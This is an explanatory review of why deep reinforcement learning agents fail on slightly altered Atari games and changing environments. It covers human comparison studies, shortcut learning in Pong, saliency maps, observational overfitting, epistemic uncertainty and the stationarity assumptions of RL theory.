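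Which agent holds up best also changes from one variant to the next, so testing on only one game would be misleading. In Fishing Derby, where two players compete to catch fish, PPO fell from 41 to −98 and DQN from 32 to −90 when the fish swapped sides, but IMPALA only fell from 34 to 27. In a variant of Freeway where the cars stand still at the edge of the road, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39, while IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11 and i-DQN's from 33 to 0.

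IMPALA did best overall, but it is not clear why. The researchers suggest its V-trace correction, many parallel actors and smoother updates as reasons, but its larger network could also have helped. A comparison with PPO would help test this, but the paper describes PPO's encoder as the standard small network in one place and as an IMPALA-style network in another. If PPO used the larger network, the network alone cannot explain IMPALA's advantage.

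IMPALA's average may also overstate its robustness. Researchers have no expert human scores for the variants, so they normalise with the expert's score in the ordinary game, and some variants offer far more points than that game. In Asterix, swapping the main character for Obelix raises the score of random play from 219 to 2,063, and IMPALA's from 3,543 to 240,218. In Star Gunner, stopping the flying enemies from moving raises IMPALA's score from 166,881 to 878,106. The interquartile mean only partly limits the effect of such results. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 variants that the researchers also tested on people.

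### Are the changed games easier?

The researchers describe most of their variants as simplifications that a player who understood the game would find no harder than the original, so greater difficulty should not explain a drop in score on these. Some variants remove the game's main difficulty. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variant stops all the cars. DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to 8, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes. When the floes were lined up and still, DQN's score fell from 5,431 to 198.

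The researchers recruited players online to test whether people find the variants easier, and gave each player one game. Players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the ordinary game for 15 minutes and the variant for another 15. High scorers earned a bonus of up to £3. The final data cover 128 people and 15 games, with eight or nine people per game. The table shows mean scores for eight of the games, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

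| Game and change | Ordinary game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stopped | 17.7 (12 to 22) | 35.8 (32 to 39) |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 (200 to 791) | 2,431 (1,616 to 3,414) |
| River Raid: firing only when necessary | 2,407 (1,428 to 3,584) | 13,223 (8,391 to 18,407) |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 8.4 (3 to 14) | 10.3 (4 to 19) |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 238 (148 to 338) | 287 (175 to 436) |
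| Boxing: player red | −2.8 (−5 to 0) | −0.9 (−7 to 6) |
| Bank Heist: two extra police cars | 269 (98 to 506) | 242 (72 to 470) |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 997 (518 to 1,492) | 674 (305 to 1,206) |

People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The gains in Freeway, Kangaroo and River Raid are large and the intervals do not overlap, so these variants are clearly easier for people. The intervals for the colour changes and the shifted shields overlap almost completely. These changes may make no difference to people, but with so few players we can't rule out a moderate loss.

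Ms. Pac-Man is the clearest exception. By the performance-change formula, people lost 37 per cent in the new maze. The researchers suggest that they were tired, or that they had learned a safe route that no longer existed. DQN did much worse than people, losing 90 per cent, but the variant does not look like a simplification. In Bank Heist, people lost 5 per cent while every pixel-based agent scored zero. That variant replaces two banks with police cars that constantly chase the player, and gives a larger reward for each robbery.

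The people were also beginners. In Breakout they averaged 8 points, compared with about 30 for a professional tester and 391 for the PPO agent. In Boxing they did worse than random play in both versions, so it is hard to tell from these results how well an expert would keep a high score. The comparison would be fairer with people who had practised until they matched the agents.

The order of play also favoured people. They all played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes with the ordinary game, and could keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Practice may explain some of the smaller gains but is unlikely to account for a fivefold rise in Kangaroo.

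A change can also make a game easier for people while altering how points are scored. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her baby and earns points for reaching it, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys and coconuts reduced PPO's score from 13,525 to 0 and IMPALA's from 6,244 to 0. The researchers observe that agents in this game tend to fight enemies rather than rescue the baby. An agent that has learned only to fight can't earn points when there are no enemies. That is a serious failure to learn the game's goal, but it is a different problem from being misled by a small change in the picture.

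This objection mostly doesn't apply to the colour changes, since the agent could have kept its score by playing exactly as before. The results for Breakout, Boxing and River Raid are therefore the study's best evidence of brittleness, even though there is little human data for colour changes.

These results don't show how often small changes cause failure. The researchers picked the 15 variants in the human study partly because most agents had already done badly on them, so the set shows that failures can be severe but will exaggerate how common they are.

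### Tests on rebuilt games

The team presented *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* at two workshops in 2025. Several of its members then rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch in code that runs on graphics processors (*JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). The new code makes training much faster and allows changes that editing the console's memory cannot produce, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo.

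PPO agents were trained on 15 of the rebuilt games, for 10 million steps each, and tested zero-shot on modified versions. Their performance fell in most combinations of game and change, including many where the change simplified the game, and rarely rose. In several games, replacing the images of objects without changing the gameplay made the agents fail.

This supports the earlier result with new software and newly trained agents, but it is not an independent replication because the two teams overlap. Training was also shorter, at ten million steps (about 40 million frames, a fifth of the earlier amount), and more predictable, because the games did not randomly repeat actions. Witty and colleagues' results suggest that predictable training can itself make an agent more brittle.

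Rebuilding the games introduced another kind of small change that nobody had designed as a test. The new games closely imitate the originals but can differ slightly in timing, collisions and random numbers. Delfosse and colleagues report that these differences prevent agents trained on one version from transferring directly to the other, although they give no scores for this. If so, an agent can fail in what a person would consider the same game.

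Delfosse and colleagues also acknowledge that some modifications change a game's difficulty, its objective or the best way to play it. They recommend reporting visual changes separately from changes to the rules or rewards. The main averages in the 2025 study combine all these types of change.

Six of that study's 32 variants appear to change only colours or scenery. By the performance-change formula, PPO lost nearly all its performance in three of them (the red paddle and ball, the red boxer and the recoloured River Raid). In the other three, it lost 47 per cent without the mountains in Star Gunner, lost 19 per cent with black cars in Freeway and gained 6 per cent with red bricks. DQN also lost nearly all its performance in the first three, but it lost 63 per cent with the black cars and only 14 per cent without the mountains. IMPALA also lost nearly all its performance in Boxing and River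 Raid, but it kept a quarter with the red paddle and ball and lost no more than 18 per cent in any of the other three.

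## Why does a small change cost so much?

Researchers have offered four main explanations. An agent may rely on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action in training but isn't what makes it right. Its network may fit details of the picture that are irrelevant to the game. Its training may leave it unable to tell which of several possible environments it is in. And one wrong action may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. All four can be true of the same agent. The sensitive input directions that attackers exploit may also contribute, but they don't explain well the failures in which every frame looks ordinary.

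### Playing Pong by following the opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The game's code moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of more than 99 per cent between the two heights. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by following the opponent's. The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable cue than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

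Delfosse and colleagues examined an agent designed to be easy to inspect. It receives a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and picks an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. They noticed that in Pong, the tree tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, both this agent and ordinary pixel-based agents fell to about the level of random play, although the ball was as visible as before.

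Removing an object from the picture might confuse an agent for other reasons. HackAtari's LazyEnemy variant is a cleaner test because the opponent stays in view and its paddle freezes only while the ball is travelling towards the agent, which is when the agent has to decide where to go. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* gives the scores, which can range from −21 to 21.

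| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA's small drop could be noise, since its confidence intervals overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10). It was also much weaker at ordinary Pong than most of the other agents. Playing the lazy opponent isn't harder for someone who watches the ball. Beginners in the human study averaged −15.2 in ordinary Pong and −12.2 against the lazy opponent.

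The agents didn't need the shortcut. When Delfosse and colleagues left the opponent out of the list of objects, their inspectable agent learned to play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. It won points with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

This explanation doesn't predict which cue an agent will pick up. Some PPO agents in the HackAtari study received a separate image layer for each type of object instead of the normal screen. They saw the same opponent, but their score fell only from 19 to 17. They had trained for a fifth as long as the ordinary PPO agents, so the form of the input may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

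Experiments in simple mazes also give mixed results. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from early in training also persisted after the agents trained on a different goal. Still, the agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and in about 90 per cent of new pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

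### Why saliency maps missed it

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. Researchers can make one by blurring or masking small regions and measuring how much the output changes, or by calculating the output's gradient with respect to each pixel. Maps of the Pong agents highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect if the agents had learned the game properly.

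Those maps weren't necessarily wrong. A map shows how strongly a region affects the output, but not what the network computes from it. For example, a network could use the ball to tell which way play is moving and still take its height from the opponent's paddle. A map of ordinary frames also can't show what happens when the opponent stops following the ball, so someone has to change the game to find out.

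Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers seldom ran such tests. In 11 papers, they counted 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, only three of which had further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested an A2C agent. In Amidar, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Resetting the displayed score or replacing it with random numbers made the agent earn fewer points, usually because it died early, but the map hardly changed. In Breakout, the map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at such gaps. The highlighting weakened when the bricks were moved to one side and strengthened when they were moved to the other, so it depended on the gap's position as well as its presence.

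The map also depends on the method used to make it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared methods on 50 agents trained on custom versions of Pong. Three of the methods gave more weight to the agent's displayed score than did layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network.

Maps are still useful for deciding what to test, which is how Atrey and colleagues recommend using them. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a map of another Pong agent highlighted the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, neither of which a player needs in order to win. That map would have been a good reason to try freezing the opponent's paddle.

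### Fitting to the scoreboard

The opponent's paddle is at least part of the game. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when an agent fits to things that are not. They model the image as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The state of the game is s, and the level is θ. The function f produces the features that matter, which are the same in every level, and g_θ produces irrelevant features that differ between levels. The function h combines them into one observation. Because the rules never change, any loss of performance in a new level must come from g_θ.

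For example, suppose the right action is a number s, and the agent receives two inputs, f and g, which both equal s in its only training level. The agent computes w₁f + w₂g, which is correct there whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates and end at 0.5 each. In a new level where f still equals s but g = −s, the agent outputs 0.5s − 0.5s = 0, whatever the right action is. More training on the first level would not have helped, because the training error was already zero.

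Song and colleagues prove more generally that if a linear policy makes a single decision and its weights start at random values, gradient descent on one level cannot remove the weight on irrelevant features. In their simulations of longer control tasks, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. This could be a serious problem for agents that play from images, which contain thousands of pixels but often only a few objects that matter.

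One experiment used a real game, Sonic the Hedgehog, in which the agent earns reward for moving right through a level. The timer runs and the background slides past as the agent moves, so both are correlated with progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer reached the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking them out during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for the standard small network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA network. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs. But the rewards remained far below 5,000, so the scoreboard probably explains only a small part of the gap between training and unseen levels.

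The design of a network affects how easily it fits to irrelevant features. In one test, Song and colleagues showed networks only the irrelevant part of the image. The standard network could memorise 30 levels of a simple control task. The IMPALA network could memorise two levels but not five, and a deeper version could not memorise even two. The IMPALA network had only slightly more parameters than the standard one (622,000 against 600,000), so its structure probably matters more than its size. Its lower tendency to fit to irrelevant features may be one reason IMPALA did better than the other agents in the altered Atari games.

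Irrelevant features could explain why PPO did worse in Star Gunner without the mountains. This explanation fits the red paddle and ball in Breakout less well, because the model assumes that relevant features look the same in every level, and the colour, though irrelevant, belongs to the objects that matter most. The explanation doesn't fit the lazy opponent in Pong at all, because the game draws everything as usual.

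### Not knowing which world it is

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that limited training causes a problem even when the agent can see everything that matters. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training covers only some of the situations the agent may meet. Call this evidence D.
2. Many different MDPs fit D equally well but differ elsewhere. Given the evidence, each candidate M has some probability P(M | D).
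3. In a new situation, the agent acts in one of these MDPs without knowing which. The full state is therefore the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s.
4. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP, even if no M hides anything by itself. Ghosh and colleagues call it the "epistemic POMDP", because the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know about the world.
5. If the probabilities are right, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this POMDP, which is the average of J_M(π) over P(M | D), where J_M(π) is the return of policy π in M.
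6. The best policy in a POMDP generally uses memory of what has happened so far. If it has no memory, it may have to choose partly at random. Standard training instead looks for the best policy in a single MDP, where one fixed action per state is enough. Such a policy can do arbitrarily badly in the POMDP.

They demonstrate this with a guessing game. The agent must name the piece of clothing in a picture, and it loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. Their DQN agent kept repeating the same wrong guess on new pictures. Versions that guessed at random after a mistake, or worked through the labels in order of likelihood, did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

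Suppose a new picture has a 90 per cent chance of being a shirt and a 10 per cent chance of being a coat, and the game stops after 100 guesses. An agent that always guesses "shirt" loses 100 points if the picture is a coat, or 10 points on average. One that switches to "coat" after a mistake loses 0.1 points on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1. It then guesses "shirt" 75 per cent of the time and loses about 0.6 points on average.

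Ghosh and colleagues also tested the idea on image-based games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. They trained four PPO policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one policy that kept any action favoured by at least one of the four. On unseen levels, the combined policy beat ordinary PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the Maze game, ordinary PPO got worse on unseen levels during training and ended up below its random starting policy, a decline the combined policy avoided.

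These results show that allowing for uncertainty helps, but not that uncertainty caused the failures in Atari games. If one policy is best in every world that fits the evidence, the agent doesn't need to know which world it is in. Breakout with a red ball is close to this case, since a policy that tracked the ball whatever its colour should do well in both versions. Missing information explains why training didn't favour that policy, but not why the policy PPO learned failed almost completely with the red ball instead of losing only part of its score.

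### One mistake leads to another

An agent's actions change what happens in the game, so a mistake affects what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture it receives.

Even without that effect, small error rates add up. Suppose an episode needs 200 correct decisions, and each has the same independent probability p of being wrong. The chance of an episode with no errors is then (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is about 82 per cent for p = 0.1 per cent and about 2 per cent for p = 2 per cent. An agent that chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time would look almost undamaged in a frame-by-frame test, but would make at least one mistake in nearly every episode.

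The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Consecutive frames look alike, so errors probably cluster, which would leave more episodes error-free than the formula predicts. Some errors are also harmless. A Pong paddle that moves the wrong way while the ball is far off has time to come back.

Feedback makes errors more likely after the first one. This can make episodes that contain an error much worse, though it doesn't change the chance of an error-free episode. At p = 2 per cent, the first error comes after about 50 decisions on average, so an agent that never recovers plays most of a 200-decision episode badly.

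Ghosh and colleagues derive a limit on how much return a policy can lose when it imperfectly imitates others. This limit grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count towards the return. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, and the square is 10,000. One factor of 100 comes from the number of steps where the policy can go wrong, and the other comes from the number of later steps each mistake can affect. The limit is a worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller.

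Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested agents in unfamiliar states without changing the environment. One agent controlled a simulated robot for part of a successful run, then another took over. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed 3.9 per cent of the time in normal testing, but 81.6 per cent when they took over from other PPO agents. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often could not recover from another agent's. Agents trained to resist altered observations also failed in 63 to 77 per cent of humanoid takeovers. For a four-legged robot, which is much harder to topple, the PPO failure rate rose only from 1.0 to 3.5 per cent.

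These agents receive measurements of the robot's body rather than images, and a takeover usually changes the state more than a single wrong action does. The experiment therefore shows how badly agents can do in unfamiliar states, but not how often their own mistakes put them in such states.

An agent's habits can also create shortcuts. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, built a small maze in which a green or purple signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals to visit. The agent can remember the signal, but once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its position is enough to identify the right goal. When the researchers added ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the right goal, and their returns fell. The agents had created the misleading correlation between position and goal themselves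 by always following the same routes.

Feedback can make an error worse, but it doesn't explain why a red ball causes the first one. Feedback also has less time to amplify errors in games that restart often. In Breakout, a new ball comes into play after a miss, so the agent gets another chance. The PPO agent still scored only 4 with the red paddle and ball, so it probably went wrong in almost every rally.

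### Which part of the agent is at fault?

If the Pong shortcut causes the failure, the problem is at least partly in the policy head, because the agent would move to the wrong place even if the encoder represented the ball and both paddles perfectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* includes a PPO agent that receives the positions and types of objects instead of an image, so poor vision can't explain its failures. Its score fell from 19 to −20 in Pong against the lazy opponent, and from 31 to 0 in Freeway when all the cars stopped. In a pixel-based agent, the encoder may also contribute, because it may never have learned to locate the ball precisely if the opponent's paddle was enough to decide where to move.

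Two parts of an agent can also learn different shortcuts. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end. The policy, which chooses actions, had learned to move right, while the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to associate reward with a location. Retraining only the policy could therefore start from misleading estimates by the critic.

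Fitting to irrelevant features suggests that the encoder is more at fault, because it should have filtered them out. In Boxing with the red boxer, the pixel-based PPO agent did worse than random play, but the agent that received object positions still scored 87. The second agent gets no colour information, so the change could not have affected it. Its score shows that a policy can play well without colour. But the two agents were trained separately, so the score doesn't show that the pixel-based agent's policy head would play well with a repaired encoder.

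If the problem is missing information, neither part is broken. Replacing one and training the replacement on the same levels would leave the same uncertainty. The agent would need more varied training, experience of the changed world, or a policy that uses what happens during an episode to work out which world it is in.

Feedback makes it harder to judge the size of the fault from the score. An encoder that causes a wrong action in only 2 per cent of frames might need just a small repair, even if the agent's score has collapsed. But if the policy head can't recover from unfamiliar states, the few errors left after the repair could keep the score low.

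## What does reinforcement-learning theory assume about a fixed world, and where does the assumption fail?

Standard theory assumes that the rules of the agent's world never change, so the same action in the same state always has the same chance of each outcome. A modified Atari game still satisfies this assumption, because the rules of Breakout with a red ball are as fixed as those of ordinary Breakout. The agent fails after moving from one fixed world to another, which the theory's guarantees don't cover. Robots and recommendation systems face a further problem because their worlds can change while they are working.

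### The assumption and what depends on it

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, write the assumption as two equations:

S_{t+1} = F(S_t, A_t, ε_t)

E[R_t | A_t, history] = r(A_t, S_t)

The function F gives the next state from the current state, the action and random noise ε_t. F and the distribution of the noise are the same at every step, so the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) don't change over time. The average reward r(s, a) doesn't change either. A stationary world can still be random. For example, an emulator that doesn't use the agent's chosen action with probability 1/4 is stationary as long as that probability stays the same.

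Three important results depend on this assumption. The first is that some stationary policy is optimal. A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, regardless of the time step, and an optimal one does at least as well on average as any policy that uses the whole history. This leaves far fewer policies to search. With ten states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fixed rules for choosing an action, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if the rule may differ at each of 100 steps.

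The second result concerns the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the next actions a′. Exactly one function Q* satisfies the equation. If we put any two estimates of Q* into the right-hand side, the largest difference between them shrinks to at most γ times its size. Repeating the calculation therefore converges to Q* from any starting estimate. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls below 0.01 within 66 rounds.

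The third result applies when the agent doesn't know P or r. In 1992, Watkins and Dayan proved that tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action, converges to Q* with probability 1. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must sum to infinity, so that the agent can overcome any bad starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. A rate of 1/n on the nth try meets both conditions.

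This theorem doesn't cover DQN, even in an ordinary game, because DQN replaces the table with a neural network in which all states share weights.

### What drift takes away

If P or r changes over time, the best action in a given state can change too, so a policy that ignores time may no longer be optimal. In *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Parker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot choosing between two slippery routes, where a change in the weather can make the worse route the better one.

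The Bellman equation loses its single solution. We can still solve it for the rules that hold at time t, but the answer is only right if the world then stops changing. Planning for known future changes requires a separate function for each time, with

Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γ Σ P_t(s′|s, a) max Q_{t+1}(s′, a′),

so there is no longer one fixed target for learning to approach.

The shrinking learning rates that guarantee Q-learning's convergence in a fixed world make it slow to adapt when the world changes. Suppose an action has earned 1 point on each of 1,000 tries and then stops earning any, while another reliably earns 0.6. With a learning rate of 1/n on the nth try, the first action's estimate is the average of all its past rewards, and the agent needs another 667 tries before that average falls below 0.6. With a constant rate of 0.1, five tries are enough, but if rewards are random,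 the estimates never settle completely. After a change, DQN would also keep training on some stored experience from the old world.

Reinforcement learning can still work approximately when the world changes slightly. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, proved that the optimal values change by at most a constant times the change in the transition probabilities or rewards. *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* covers worlds whose transition probabilities vary but stay close to those of one fixed MDP, where a form of Q-learning still ends up near, but not exactly at, the optimal values.

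However, the constant can be large. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step forever, with γ = 0.99, so its return is 100. If each step carries a 1 per cent chance of moving the agent permanently to a state where it earns no more points, the return falls to about 50.

A tiny change can also require a lot of recalculation. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) studied the smallest possible change to the transitions, in which some probability moves from one next state to another for a single action in a single state. They proved that, in the worst case, keeping the optimal value up to date through a series of such changes takes time per change almost proportional to the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps in an episode, assuming a widely accepted conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Updating the value after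 adding a new action takes much less computation than after changing an existing one.

This is because values depend on one another. If one action starts leading somewhere much better, the best action can change in almost every state from which the agent could get there. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that it may therefore be better to start again than to update the old solution. A local change in the world may need more than a local repair, but this is a worst-case result, and real changes may be much easier to handle.

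Some changes don't affect which actions are best. Doubling every reward, for example, just doubles Q*. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that Q-learning can converge even in some non-stationary worlds, if situations the agent treats as the same state always have the same optimal values.

### Changed worlds, changing worlds and changing data

People often use "distribution shift" for three different situations. In the altered Atari games, the world differs between training and use but stays fixed within each, and the agent no longer learns during use. When a robot's joints wear out as it works, the world changes gradually during use. When DQN gets better at Breakout, it sees more screens with few bricks left, so its data shift even though the game hasn't changed.

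*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) calls the first situation out-of-distribution generalisation and the second non-stationarity. The two can occur together, for instance when a robot trained in a simulator starts work in the real world and then slowly wears out. Wibowo and colleagues don't count data that shift only because the policy improves, since only ordinary learning has changed the process that generates the experience.

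The Q-learning theorem allows for that kind of shift. It requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, but the proportions can change. The case is harder when two agents learn at the same time, because each one's learning changes the other's world. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) notes that this violates the assumption of fixed transition probabilities and that the usual convergence results no longer apply. The lazy opponent in Pong doesn't learn, so the game against it is stationary.

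If we treat each screen image as a state, the theorem's condition that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often fails for the red ball. The agent has never tried any action in a frame with a red ball. Even a perfect table of values for ordinary Breakout would have no entries for those frames.

### Five places where a change can start

Wibowo and colleagues break one step of experience into five parts:

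p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) π(a|o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′)

At the start of an episode, p(s) is the distribution of initial states. After that, the earlier steps determine which states the agent reaches. The other parts are the observation mechanism, the policy as it actually runs, the transitions and the reward. The policy as it runs can differ from the policy as trained. For example, rounding the network's outputs to save computing time may change the agent's actions without further learning.

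The altered games fit this scheme if the state contains only what the game's rules use, such as positions and speeds.

| Change | Part that changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | Observation mechanism | Positions, movement and points |
| Breakout: agent plays through a webcam | Observation mechanism | The whole game |
| Space Invaders: shields moved | Initial state | How things move and what earns points |
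| Pong: opponent stands still | Transitions | How the game draws the screen and awards points |

The red ball therefore does not change the underlying MDP. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) similarly notes that an agent's perception can change over time while the physics of its world stays the same.

Wibowo and colleagues would classify the red ball differently. They treat colours and layouts that are fixed at the start of an episode as part of the initial state, and use the observation mechanism for things like camera position. This is reasonable for Atari games, because HackAtari recolours objects by changing values in the console's memory, which is part of the machine's state. But it puts a new colour and a moved shield in the same category, even though only the shield affects the game. Leaving colour out of the state is more useful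 for working out what to repair.

The shields are also a borderline case. Moving them changes only the starting state if their position is a state variable, but it changes the transitions if their position is a constant in the model.

Robustness to one kind of change is a poor guide to robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published tests of two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, on a simulated robot hand. PIE-G lost 30 per cent of its success rate under large colour changes and 81 per cent under large changes of camera view. SGQN lost 64 per cent under the colour changes and 43 per cent under the camera changes. These figures are approximate, because the researchers read the original success rates off published graphs.

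### One small world, five changes

Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which DQN, A2C and PPO agents kept learning after a change. The agents had to reach a target on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles, and could see only the squares around them. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one part of the setup, then let training continue for another 150:

- The agent started on the right-hand side of the grid instead of the bottom.
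- The agent's view shifted by one square in each direction.
- The program rounded the network's outputs before choosing an action.
- The obstacles began to move one square per step.
- The reward for reaching the target fell from 10 to 1, the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 to 1, and the cost of a move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1.

The table shows how often the agents reached the target, averaged over five training runs. The first row is the average before the change, and the other rows cover the last 50 episodes.

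| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| New starting side | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| Shifted view | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| Rounded outputs | 77% | 78% | 83% |
| Moving obstacles | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| New rewards | 68% | 61% | 62% |

DQN performed well with moving obstacles and badly with the shifted view, while PPO did the opposite. No algorithm was best overall. PPO was still improving when the view shifted, so its rise from 73 to 90 per cent doesn't mean that the shift helped it. Over the whole run, every algorithm did better with no change than with any of the five changes.

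These results are better evidence that the algorithms respond differently from one another than that any one of them is robust to a particular change. There were only five runs, and several differences between the algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs. The five changes also have no common scale, so a shifted view may be a bigger change than rounded outputs. Under the new rewards, the penalty for ten moves equals the reward for reaching the target. If standing still has no penalty, an agent far from the target may get more total reward by not going there, and its lower success rate would then reflect a sensible response.

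The experiment can't show how badly an agent fails at first. The researchers measured success as an average over the previous 50 episodes, so the first episode after a change could move the figure by at most 2 percentage points. DQN's average fell by exactly 2 points with the new starting side, which means all five DQN agents failed their first episode.

### Why worlds change after deployment

Atari games keep their rules unless someone edits them, but many practical systems have no such stability. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, name four sources of change after deployment:

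- The agent's own actions change its world. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content can change what its users like.
- The world changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or shifts in a market.
- People change the goal, for example because of a new regulation or safety requirement.
- New situations come up that a limited period of training didn't include, among them rare disasters.

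Behdin and colleagues use the ride-hailing company Lyft to illustrate the first source. Sending a driver to a passenger moves the driver, which changes the matches available later. They also point out that a factory robot repeating one task can look stationary for a long time while wear slowly reduces its accuracy.

Only some of these cases are non-stationary in the strict sense. Outside changes usually alter the transitions, and new goals alter the reward. But if a rare disaster has the same small probability every day, the world is stationary and the agent just hasn't learned enough about it, which is the problem of limited training that Ghosh and colleagues describe. Whether Lyft's drivers make the world non-stationary depends on how the state is defined. If the state includes every driver's location, sending one across town is an ordinary transition.

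Behdin and colleagues conclude that agents that still receive a reliable reward after deployment should keep learning. The distinction matters less for this argument because a fixed agent can fail in either case.

### Can a bigger model restore the fixed world?

The example of the drivers suggests that we can address all these difficulties by including whatever changes in the state. Let ω stand for the friction in a robot's joints, the tastes of a user or the program that moves the opponent in Pong. The full state is then (ω, s), and a fixed rule describes how ω and s change together. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models gradual drift with such a variable, which the agent can't observe. In the extreme case, ω can be the time, and the rules for a state at a particular moment can't change because that moment comes only once.

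The larger model can lead to better decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that earns 8 points a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors. If each day of running lowers all later rewards by 1 per cent, running earns about 634 points over 100 days, while walking earns 800. An agent that treats the wear as an outside change will run every day, because running always earns more that day. If the state includes the wear, the agent can work out that walking is better.

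The problem then becomes partially observable, because the agent often can't see ω. The best policy may need memory to estimate ω, and the four frames a standard Atari agent receives may not be enough. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that writing down states and actions doesn't make a problem an MDP. The state must also contain the information needed to predict what happens next.

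This preserves the theorem, since the larger model has fixed rules and a fixed policy over histories can be optimal in it. But it doesn't help an agent that has already trained with only one value of ω, because the agent's weights fit that case and its training didn't cover the others.

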